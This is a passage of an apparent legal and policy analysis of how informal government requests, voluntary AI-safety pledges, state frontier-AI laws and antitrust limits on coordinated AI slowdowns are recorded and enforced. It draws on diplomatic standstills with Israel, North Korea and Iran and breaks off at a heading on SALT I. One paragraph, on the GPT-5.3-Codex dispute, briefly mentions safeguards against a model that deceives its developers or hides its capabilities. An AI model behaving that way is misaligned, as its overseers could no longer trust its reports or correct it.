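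In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese officials had told technology companies not to buy Nvidia's H200 chips unless necessary. Its sources could not say whether this was a formal ban or a temporary measure. Later that month Reuters reported that Beijing had approved a first batch for several large firms. Unlike a published ban, unwritten guidance let Beijing change direction without announcing or explaining it, and left the firms unsure from one month to the next what Beijing wanted.

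Nvidia's disclosures support these reports only indirectly. The company said in November 2025 that large orders for the H20 had not materialised in the previous quarter, and blamed geopolitics and Chinese competition. In February 2026 it said it had earned nothing from licensed H200 sales to China and did not know whether China would allow any imports. Both statements are consistent with official pressure, but weak demand could explain part of the missing sales.

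The American case is better documented. In April 2025 the US government privately informed Nvidia that the H20 now needed an export licence, the same technique it later used on Anthropic. In July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. In August the government began issuing them, and Trump told reporters he had agreed with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the government would take 15% of the sales. He said he had first asked for 20%.

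Nvidia's quarterly report to the Securities and Exchange Commission that month was more careful. It told investors that officials had "expressed an expectation" of a 15% share but had published no regulation codifying it, and warned that such a request could lead to litigation. Lawyers doubted that any regulation could. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export-control statute forbids charging a fee for a licence application. When the government wanted 25% of the revenue from H200 sales, it used a published tariff, in January 2026, on chips that pass through the United States. The 15% was a demand that nobody had put in a form a court could examine, made by an official who could withhold the licence. (Chips return later as part of the trade truce between Washington and Beijing.)

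### When a request becomes coercion

American officials may ask companies for almost anything and argue for it forcefully. The main constitutional limit is the First Amendment. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that in 2018 Maria Vullo, then head of New York's financial regulator, had met executives of the insurer Lloyd's and offered to overlook unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, violated the First Amendment, because an official cannot use the threat of legal action against a third party to punish or suppress views she dislikes.

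The Court considered four factors that lower courts use: the official's words and tone, whether she had power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. None is decisive alone. With GPT-5.6, Commerce clearly had power over OpenAI and had just used it on a competitor. Lutnick reportedly gave a warning. But OpenAI called its decision voluntary, and there is no public record of anyone mentioning a penalty.

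OpenAI would also have had a more basic difficulty, because *Vullo* concerns pressure aimed at speech and the government's stated worry about GPT-5.6 was hacking. The courts have not settled whether releasing a model is speech. Anthropic might have had a better claim, because the Department of War had already designated it a supply-chain risk in February and some observers suspected that the government was singling it out. Anthropic would still have had to prove that motive.

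Other legal routes are narrow. Congress exempted most decisions under the 2018 export-control law from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. The members of Congress who wrote to Lutnick questioned whether he had followed the law's own procedures. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, later told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). The controls ended before any court ruled on the dispute. Even a plaintiff who proves that the government broke the law may gain little. In 2025 an appeals court found Vullo immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted. A legally doubtful threat can therefore still be effective if a company's losses within weeks would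 exceed what it could recover through years of litigation.

### Why an official's assurance is hard to enforce

A company that agrees to wait usually hopes for something in return, such as approval by a certain date or a promise that the government won't issue an order. The company can seldom enforce such a promise.

The leading case on whether an official's mistaken assurance binds the government is *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947). In 1945 Idaho farmers told a federal agency's local agent that they were reseeding land where winter wheat had failed. He said the crop was covered, and they insured it. When a drought destroyed the crop, the agency refused to pay because its regulations excluded reseeded wheat. The Supreme Court sided with the agency, so anyone who deals with the government bears the risk that an official has promised more than he is allowed to. In 1990 the Court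 denied benefits to a retired Navy welder who had earned too much after relying on out-of-date advice from a Navy employee. It noted that it had reversed every lower-court decision it had reviewed that held the government to an official's mistaken statement, but it declined to rule out that such a statement could ever be binding.

A company can use two exceptions. First, a real contract, made by an official with the authority to make it, can entitle the company to damages. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), healthy savings banks had taken over failing ones in return for favourable accounting rules, and the government was liable for breach when Congress changed those rules. Second, a company can defend itself against punishment by showing that official guidance misled it about what was legal. An assurance is therefore more useful for contesting a fine than for forcing an agency to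 approve a release.

Nvidia's experience in 2025 shows that a government assurance may be worth little commercially. The government granted the licences it had promised, but officials expected 15% of the sales revenue in return, a condition Nvidia had not mentioned when it announced the assurance in July. If Lutnick had promised Altman in June to leave OpenAI alone after a two-week wait, OpenAI would have had no practical way to hold him to it. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic was at least in writing, but it expressly left him free to change his mind.

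### What each side should record

The company should make its record within hours, while the people on the call still agree about what they heard. The most useful step is a short message to the official who called, for example:

*"At your office's request, we will limit Model X to the attached list of customers until 10 July. We understand this to be voluntary. You told us that your concern is Y and that you will finish testing by 8 July. Please tell us today if we have misunderstood."*

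If the official did not reply, it would be much harder for them to claim later that the company had refused or had agreed to more, though their silence would not make this a contract.

The company should also keep its own note of:

- the time of each call, who spoke, for which office, and whether that person had authority to decide. In June OpenAI heard from two White House offices and from Commerce;
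- the words used, especially "ask", "require" or "warn", and any mention of licences, contracts or investigations;
- the evidence officials provided. Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak;
- what it agreed to hold back, what it will continue to do, and what it expects in return;
- what it would have done without the request. A company that had planned a phased launch anyway gave up less than one that had not;
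- what it has told customers and investors, in words that match the note.

The government's record serves a different purpose. Officials may have to show Congress or a judge that a request really was a request, and their successors will need to know what the company promised. They should write down:

- who approved the request and which agencies agreed to it;
- the legal power they would use if the company refused, or the fact that they have none. If refusal carries no penalty, they should tell the company so in writing;
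- the specific risk, the test that would show it is under control, and who will run that test;
- the date on which the request lapses unless someone renews it;
- whether they have asked the same of other companies with comparable models, and if not, why not;
- every commitment the company makes, in a single list that both sides have seen, with the commitments whose breach would bring back an order marked as such.

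## What holds a company to its promise

OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Most company promises have no such threat behind them. Critics can complain if a company breaks one, but a court or regulator can act only if the promise falls under a wider law. Much then depends on how the company worded the promise.

### The White House Accord, clause by clause

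President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

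The Accord is one page long. The wording in the table comes from The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The word "should" comes from Eastland (2026), *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*.

| Subject | Key words | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for safe development | "we believe" | Nothing, because it is an opinion |
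| Controls on models during training and use | "should" | Having no controls, since the text sets no standard for them |
| An internal team to check the controls | "should" | Having no such team |
| An independent outside auditor or evaluator | "should" | Hiring nobody |
| An independent board committee to receive the reports | "should" | Appointing no committee |
| Meetings to set standards and best practices | "will meet regularly" | Not meeting |
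| Future law | "may make sense to codify" | Nothing |
| Closing sentence | "each of our companies are committed to doing this" | Failing to put the controls and audits in place |

The words "committed to doing this" in the closing sentence turn the four layers of control from advice to the industry into a promise by each signer about its own conduct. The promise is still vague, because each company decides what counts as a "robust" control and what its auditor may see. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord provides for no penalties, no supervising agency and no technical standards for the audits. Avani Desai asks who will audit the auditors, though her firm sells AI audits and so has an interest in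 the answer (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding". It had no deadlines until December, so a company that had done nothing could say it was still preparing. The 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor is the first part of the Accord that an outsider can clearly see a company miss.

### How well companies kept the 2023 commitments

Several of the same companies had made more detailed promises to President Biden. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted eight voluntary commitments, and nine more companies joined over the following year. They agreed to test models for dangers with outside help before release, protect unreleased weights, develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images, and publish reports on what their models could and could not do. The commitments about particular models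 applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

Unlike the 2023 text, the Accord gives company directors a role. But it commits the companies to less openness. The auditors report to a board committee, and the companies do not promise to publish the findings.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight earlier commitments into a detailed rubric and scored all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

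These scores mean that two years later, the public could confirm only about half of what the companies had promised. The companies may have kept some of the other 47% of their promises too. A company with excellent security that it never described would score zero, and companies have good reason not to tell thieves how they guard their weights. The scores also don't measure what the companies would have done without the commitments. For the Accord, the share the public can confirm could be lower unless companies choose to publish their audits.

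### Are such pledges empty?

Defenders of the Accord say it applies a method that works elsewhere. National Law Review compares it to the independent testing that banks and public companies rely on because managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. It adds that detailed technical rules could soon be out of date. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but says other questions remain unanswered. A pledge also takes weeks to arrange, while a statute can take years.

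Critics reply that the companies promised little beyond what they were already doing. The Center for AI Safety notes that Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to accept embedded evaluators, a more specific commitment than anything in the Accord. The criticism seems right for those two companies, but an auditor and a board committee may be a real change for xAI or Meta, which had emphasized outside evaluation less.

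The best argument for voluntary pledges is that even a weak one can give legislators something to build on. Anthropic voluntarily published a safety framework in 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed with theirs. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks. In 2025 California made them compulsory for the largest developers. However, this does little for anyone relying on a weak pledge before a law is passed.

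### How a voluntary promise becomes a duty

**Deceptive statements.** The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. This applies even if the company had no duty to make the promise. In 2011, the FTC charged Facebook with telling users that they could keep information private and then sharing it. Facebook accepted an order, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. An order typically comes before a fine because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind.

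State law can reach further. In 1998 a Californian activist, Marc Kasky, sued Nike over its public claims about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike argued that it was joining a political debate. California's Supreme Court held in 2002 that the claims could be commercial speech, which false-advertising law covers, and Nike settled the next year. An AI company would take a similar risk if it falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its models.

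A promise about the future is harder to challenge as deceptive. It is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or still claims to follow it after stopping. If the company openly drops the promise, its later conduct usually isn't deceptive.

**Duties to investors.** A company that sells shares is liable for false statements that would matter to a reasonable investor. Vague ideals generally don't count. Hewlett-Packard shareholders claimed that the company's ethics code had misled them, since its chief executive had broken it, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because the code was aspirational. Definite statements are riskier, especially in the registration statement for a first public sale of shares, where the company can be liable even for an innocent mistake and the usual legal protection for forecasts does not apply. That liability is a reason to take seriously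 Anthropic's share-sale filing of 26 October, which disclosed the decision to delay its next training run. Amodei's essay announced the decision five weeks later.

Directors also have to make a genuine effort to monitor the risks most central to their business. In 2021 a Delaware judge let shareholders sue Boeing's directors for having no proper board-level system to monitor aircraft safety, and the case settled for $237.5 million. The Accord's board committees may have a similar effect, because their members can't say they didn't know once auditors have warned them in writing.

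**Contract and reliance.** A promise to the public is rarely a contract, because nobody has given anything in exchange for it. American courts sometimes enforce a promise without an exchange if the promise was clear and someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. A promise of "robust internal controls" would very probably be too vague. A company that wants to bind itself can put the promise into its contracts with customers, or give its evaluator a contractual right to publish. It could also exchange promises with a rival, but an exchange of promises to slow down would raise competition law issues.

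**State laws on safety frameworks.** California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers who have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The company chooses most of the framework's content, and the state can punish it for not following the framework.

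A developer can change its framework but must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, though the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. The smallest company with the full duties takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than a day's revenue. If waiting a month would cost a company far more than the fine, the fine alone won't make it wait. The company may worry more about publicity, or about an employee using the law's whistleblower protections.

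New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it resembles California's law and carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) argues that how California implements its law will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Both states also face federal opposition, and in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

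### Anthropic removes its pledge to pause

Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It offered regular reports on risk and a published plan for improving safety instead.

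Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead. He has a point, since a careful developer that drops out leaves less careful ones in the lead. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. The pledge was valuable because it did not depend on what they did, and the company withdrew it when competition made it harder to keep.

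No one had an obvious way to stop Anthropic from changing its pledge. The company announced the change openly, so a deception claim would have to show that the pledge was false when Anthropic made it or while it stood. Its users had no contract that included the pledge. California's SB 53 probably did not help either, because Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy that law and said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Even if the pledge had been in the compulsory framework, the company could have removed it by publishing a new version and giving its reasons.

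Anthropic had also signed the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below set thresholds. The promise had no legal force and each company chose its own thresholds, so the pledge to pause would last only as long as the company wanted to keep it. By late October Anthropic had decided to delay its next training run anyway, for its own reasons.

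### OpenAI and the wording of its framework

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about a framework that was still in force. OpenAI released this coding model on 5 February 2026 and, as a precaution, treated it as the first to reach "High" cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards required at each level of danger. Days later the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards against misalignment, which the group read the framework as requiring for any model at that level. These safeguards protect against a model that deceives its developers or hides what it can do, rather than a user who misuses it.

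OpenAI did not claim to have applied all those safeguards. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require them only when a model combined high cyber capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability, a judgment based partly on indirect tests. A spokesperson told Fortune the company was confident it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the text did not look ambiguous to him.

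The attorney general's office declined at the time to say whether it was investigating. No penalty or ruling against OpenAI is publicly known, so the accusation remains unproven. The critics seem to have the better reading if the framework didn't mention autonomy where it imposed the requirement. SB 53 makes it easy for a company that wants to rely on a narrower meaning to publish the clarification before the release. If the company explains only afterwards, outsiders can't tell an honest drafting mistake from an excuse.

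The case also shows a weakness in laws that hold companies to their own words, because such laws give company lawyers a reason to choose vaguer ones. A framework with numbers is easier to enforce, so a company that volunteers them takes on more legal risk than a rival that writes "appropriate safeguards".

### Amodei's essay and the limit set by competition law

Kaplan's reason for dropping the pledge was that a company shouldn't have to stop alone. The natural remedy is for the companies to stop together, and Amodei proposed a version of this on 12 September 2026 in his first essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The law firm Holland & Knight describes its three steps:

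1. Each company admits embedded evaluators, much as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and limits. A model that shows a certain dangerous ability, such as breaking into software on its own at a given rate, would have to pass set alignment tests before its developer could go further. The limits could also cover training compute, the design of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI.
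3. Governments extend the limits worldwide, including to authoritarian countries, with inspections to verify them.

The second step, unlike the first, needs agreement between rivals. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

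The same day, Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI (now also called SpaceXAI), posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). According to the lawsuit that followed, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that Altman wrote in a later post that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation to begin".

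Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some kinds as automatically illegal, or illegal *per se*, including a bare agreement between competitors to produce less. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction on output, and that good safety reasons would probably not save it if the court found it illegal *per se*. A court would view a joint investment in safety research very differently if each company still decided its own timetable.

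Two older cases support the warning. A society of engineers forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering produced dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not argue that competition itself was harmful. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls. They settled by accepting an order against such agreements. Their motive was much worse than Amodei's, but the case shows that an agreement to slow a technology can be a restraint of trade even if nobody fixes a price.

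### *Buist v. Anthropic*

Four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay appeared. They want to represent all paying subscribers, and they seek an injunction and treble damages (three times the loss). According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they rely almost entirely on public statements and press reports. They treat the essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance, and they describe the resulting agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

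The plaintiffs argue that competitors are not allowed to settle safety worries among themselves, and that subscribers will get less for their money if products improve more slowly. They do not claim the worries are fake. They cite Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's refusal to wait for one as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They also cite OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, who confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

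Tom's Hardware reports that the plaintiffs trace the coordination to a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, and attributes it to the laboratories. The statement appears to be the July letter from the companies' employees. Employees who sign a letter don't normally commit their employers. The letter was also an appeal to government, and the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that competitors may lobby together for laws that would restrict competition. The same rule probably protects much of Amodei's essay, though not a private arrangement to start before the government acts.

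The companies did not immediately comment on the suit, but they can argue first that there was no agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs need more than evidence of competitors behaving alike. Even that evidence is hard to find here, since "Dario is right" names no model, date or limit. Altman's definite promise was about evaluators, who don't reduce output. Google also kept releasing new models in the autumn.

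The plaintiffs could answer with a 1939 case. A manager of Texas cinemas sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded minimum ticket prices and other restrictions. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct proof that they had discussed it, because each went along knowing that the others had received the same invitation. An open essay followed by same-day replies resembles that letter. But the distributors changed how they did business, so the plaintiffs still need to show that at least two companies slowed down together. The weeks of talks that Lehane mentioned may therefore matter more than anything the executives posted.

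The companies can also argue that subscribers lost nothing. Calculating damages would require estimating how good Claude or ChatGPT would have been without the alleged pact, and how much of any delay came from safety failures that would have stopped the work anyway. The claim looks weak on the public evidence, and no court is known to have ruled on it yet. But it still affects what executives will dare to say to each other, and a standstill requires them to discuss a good deal.

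### Lawful ways to hold back together

**Separate decisions.** A company can always pause for its own reasons. It may also watch its rivals and start again if they don't pause, because competition law forbids agreements but leaves each company free to react to what it sees. Companies could in principle sustain the mutual restraint of the repeated game without discussing it, but they would have to guess what the others meant by a pause, and two companies that define it differently may each think the other is cheating.

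The antitrust risk comes from offering to stop if rivals do. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a printer of advertising inserts, because its chief executive had used an investor call to tell a rival its terms for ending a price war. The FTC did not need to show that the rival had accepted. Anthropic's latest delay depends only on the company's own standards, which makes it legally safer than a conditional offer but a weaker basis for a standstill.

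**Joint safety testing.** Companies can share methods for finding dangers, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they tested each other's models in 2025. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge joint research by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government in time face only single damages. Holland & Knight considers this protection partial. It helps two laboratories that develop a test together, but it helps much less if they agree to halt training whenever a model fails the test. The laboratories would be safer publishing the test and letting each company decide what to do with the result.

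**Government clearance.** The Center for AI Safety suggests that the Accord's promise of regular meetings might serve as the waiver Amodei wanted. Officials may treat it that way, but relying on that would be unwise. In the 1930s large oil companies bought surplus petrol to support prices and later said that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held in 1940 that such informal approval gave them no immunity. Trump can't repeal the Sherman Act by signing a one-page document, and subscribers and state attorneys general can sue even if his Justice Department does not.

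A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan under antitrust law. A favourable letter lowers the risk of a government suit but doesn't stop private ones. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act goes further by letting the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and giving those who follow them a defence in antitrust cases. Officials used it in 2020 for medical supplies during the pandemic. But Congress wrote it mainly to help industry prepare and produce more for national defence. Shared work on securing model weights might fit that purpose, but an agreement to train fewer models fits it badly.

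Congress could exempt specified safety agreements from antitrust law, as it did in 2015 for companies that share information about cyber threats. An exemption for agreements to slow AI development would have to say which limits it covers and for how long, or it could protect an ordinary cartel. Congress could instead impose the limit itself, for example by making every developer wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one. Companies would then be waiting to comply with the law and would not need an agreement.

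Either statute would settle the question only under US law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The laboratories also sell in Europe, so they would need legal advice on EU competition law even for a slowdown that the US government had approved.

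## Writing the record: how disputed words break or save a standstill

A lawful standstill that both sides want can still fail because they read its words differently. Suppose two developers have promised not to train new models, and one of them begins reinforcement learning on an old model. If the other complains, the first can answer that it never made a promise, that the promise didn't cover reinforcement learning, or that the run never happened. A shared record settles disputes about whether the promise exists, and a definition settles disputes about its scope, but only evidence of what the developer did can settle disputes about breach.

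Negotiators have had all three disputes over earlier standstills. In each case it matters whether the wording caused the failure or only gave an excuse to a party that had already decided what to do.

### Did anyone promise? Israeli settlements, 2003 to 2009

In April 2003 the United States and its partners published a peace plan called the "road map". It required Israel to freeze all settlement activity in the occupied territories, including "natural growth" (building for settlers' growing families). Over the following months, Prime Minister Ariel Sharon's aides discussed a looser standard with two White House officials, Stephen Hadley and Elliott Abrams. Under this standard, Israel would found no new settlements, take no more land for settlements, offer no special subsidies, and build only inside each settlement's existing construction line. Sharon announced these four limits in a speech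 in December 2003.

In April 2004 Sharon's chief of staff, Dov Weissglas, wrote to Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, that an Israeli team and the American ambassador, Daniel Kurtzer, would mark the construction lines on aerial photographs. The two sides never finished marking them. President Bush sent Sharon a letter that month about Israel's future borders, but it did not set out the four limits.

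In 2009 President Obama demanded a complete freeze on settlement construction, and the new Israeli government replied that Bush had accepted growth inside the construction lines. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said in June that there had been no "informal or oral enforceable agreements". Abrams wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that there had been an agreement, and that Sharon had relied on it when he pulled out of Gaza. Kurtzer denied in the *Washington Post* that there had been an agreement, noting that the lines had never been finished.

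Clinton's word "enforceable" set a standard that no informal understanding could meet. Earlier that month, she had acknowledged that people said there had been oral agreements, but said they had not become part of the official American position. Abrams and Clinton could therefore both have been right about the facts, because the officials had probably reached an understanding that their successors could not find in the files.

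Obama wanted a full freeze anyway, so the missing record did not cause the change of policy, but it let his administration deny the understanding instead of withdrawing from it. If there had been a signed document, Clinton would have had to say that the United States was changing its position, and Israel could have asked for something in return. Because the lines were also missing, even an administration that accepted the understanding could not have said whether a given house complied with it.

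The Israeli government then announced its own halt in November 2009, stopping new housing starts in the West Bank for ten months. The halt excluded East Jerusalem and about 3,000 homes already under way. Palestinians and many others thought the exclusions were far too wide, but everyone knew what they were, and the halt ended on the announced date.

### The same words with two meanings: North Korea, 2012

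On 29 February 2012 the United States and North Korea each announced the results of talks held in Beijing the week before. The press called the agreement the Leap Day deal. The U.S. State Department's *US Statement on US-DPRK Bilateral Discussions* (2012) contains both announcements, which differ on almost every subject.

| Subject | American statement | North Korean statement |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles | A moratorium on "long-range missile launches" | A moratorium on "long-range missile launches" |
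| Yongbyon nuclear site | All nuclear activities stop, including uranium enrichment | Uranium enrichment stops |
| Plutonium reactor at Yongbyon | Inspectors will confirm that it is disabled | Not mentioned |
| Duration | Not mentioned | "while productive dialogues continue" |
| Food aid | Teams will settle the details of an initial 240,000 tons | The United States promised 240,000 tons |
| Later talks | Not mentioned | Lifting sanctions and supplying reactors come first |

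Reporters noticed the differences within a day. When asked about them, State Department spokeswoman Victoria Nuland admitted that she did not have the North Korean statement in front of her. She said, "We don't see any difference", apart from the missing mention of the reactor.

The understanding broke down over missiles, the one subject on which the announcements' wording matched. Sixteen days after the announcements, North Korea said it would put a satellite into orbit. A satellite rocket uses much the same technology as a long-range missile. Nuland (2012), in *North Korean Announcement of Missile Launch*, called the plan inconsistent with the promise. A year later, the American negotiator told the Senate that his side had made it "abundantly clear" that any such launch would be a "deal-breaker" (Davies 2013, *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea*). North Korea replied that it had explained in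 all three rounds of talks that a satellite launch was not a missile launch.

Both accounts may be true. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms-control scholar, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Rockets and the Leap Day Deal* (2012) that telling the other side something is different from getting it to agree. The negotiators drafted no joint text in Beijing, so they never had to find wording both sides could accept.

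Clearer words were available. In Arms Control Wonk's *Long Range Missiles Of Any Kind* (2012), Lewis found that a joint communiqué of 2000 had covered "long-range missile launches of any kind", though he admits he can't prove without the negotiating record that "of any kind" referred to satellites. A 2009 UN Security Council resolution, which the Obama administration had drafted itself, went further and banned "any launch using ballistic missile technology". Christopher Ford, a former American arms-control official, concludes that there may have been no agreement on missiles at all (Ford (2012), in *Unpacking the U.S.-DPRK Leap Day “Agreement”*).

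Better wording would probably not have prevented the launch. Evans Revere, a former American diplomat, recalls in Brookings' *North Korea* that a North Korean official told him on 15 December 2011 that the country had a "sovereign right" to launch satellites, and warned against interference. That was two days before Kim Jong-il died and more than two months before the announcements. Revere thinks Kim had already decided to launch, and that his son could not easily reverse the decision with the centenary of the founder's birth coming in April.

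But a direct question about satellites, answered in writing, would have exposed the disagreement in February. Washington could then have kept negotiating, or announced a narrower deal on enrichment and inspectors that a rocket launch would not automatically have ended. Instead it announced an agreement that it had to abandon within weeks. North Korea launched a rocket on 13 April, and the launch failed. Four days later the North Korean government declared that it was no longer bound by the agreement and blamed American "hostile acts", according to North Korea Tech's *DPRK promises more satellite launches* (2012).

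The United States could still rely on a Security Council resolution that was binding and clearly covered the launch. The Council therefore condemned the launch unanimously without having to decide what the parties had agreed in Beijing.

### A list that kept growing: Iran, 2003 to 2005

Iran's promise to suspend uranium enrichment shows what happens when negotiators fix a vague text as they go. On 21 October 2003, Iran told Britain, France and Germany that it would voluntarily suspend all enrichment and reprocessing "as defined by the IAEA", according to the UK Parliament's *Select Committee on Foreign Affairs Minutes of Evidence*. Leaving the definition to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, let the ministers finish in a day, but Iran then began to define the suspension itself in a series of letters. The table is based on the IAEA's report of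 November 2004.

| Date of Iran's letter | What Iran would suspend | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 10 November 2003 | All work at the Natanz enrichment site, making feed material for enrichment, and importing equipment | Making centrifuge parts elsewhere |
| 29 December 2003 | Running and installing centrifuges, and new contracts for parts | Existing contracts |
| 24 February 2004 | Assembling centrifuges, and making parts "to the furthest extent possible" | Three private companies kept making parts |
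| 14 November 2004 | All of these, plus all tests and production at any uranium conversion plant | How long it would last |

The disputed words were "feed material", which here meant uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. On 29 April 2004 Iran announced that it would test its production line for the gas. The Agency objected that the quantities were large enough for the test to amount to producing feed material. Iran answered on 18 May that it "has not, at any time, made any undertaking not to produce feed material".

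Iran's own letter of 10 November contradicted this, and the Agency had published the contents the same day in *Iran to Sign Additional Protocol and Suspend Uranium Enrichment and Reprocessing* (2003). By December, though, Iran had changed the promise into a description, writing that "[t]here is no production of feed material for enrichment processes in Iran". Because that sentence described only the present, it could become untrue without Iran breaking it. The Agency and the Europeans would have done well to ask in December whether the earlier promise still stood.

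The dispute ended the first suspension. In June 2004 the Agency's board called on Iran to correct its interpretation, and Iran responded by resuming work on centrifuges under supervision. It had assembled 135 new rotors by 10 October. Each side said the other had broken the agreement. According to MEMRI, an institute that translates Middle Eastern media, the Europeans had promised in February to get Iran's case closed at the June board meeting.

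Iran seems to have wanted the conversion plant whatever the text allowed. Its chief negotiator, Hassan Rouhani, later said the calm created by the talks had helped Iran finish work there. The loose wording gave Iran time and an argument, and set the Europeans back most of a year.

The parties drafted more carefully in Paris that November. Crail and Lorenzo Sobrado, in *IAEA Board Welcomes EU-Iran Agreement*, trace the detailed list in the Paris Agreement to this experience. The agreement kept the general phrase "all enrichment related and reprocessing activities" but followed it with specific activities, including the "assembly, installation, testing or operation of gas centrifuges" (IAEA, *Communication dated 26 November 2004 received from the Permanent Representatives of France*, 2004). The Southeast Missourian (2004) reported that during the final haggling the Europeans even wanted Iran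 to clean old residues out of its centrifuges, so that it could not later blame fresh traces on earlier work.

Iran immediately tested the new wording by asking to keep 20 centrifuges running for research. The list made no exception for research, and Iran dropped the request within days. The suspension held for about eight months. The precise text did not stop Iran from ending it in August 2005, but it made the exit visible. Iran notified the Agency before restarting conversion and did not claim that the agreement allowed this.

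The suspension ended because the negotiators had left a phrase vague. Iran was to give "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans thought only giving up enrichment would meet this requirement, while Iran had inspections in mind. The vague phrase had allowed the talks to begin, but Iran left when the Europeans' offer showed what they meant by it.

### A definition only one side accepted: SALT I, 1972

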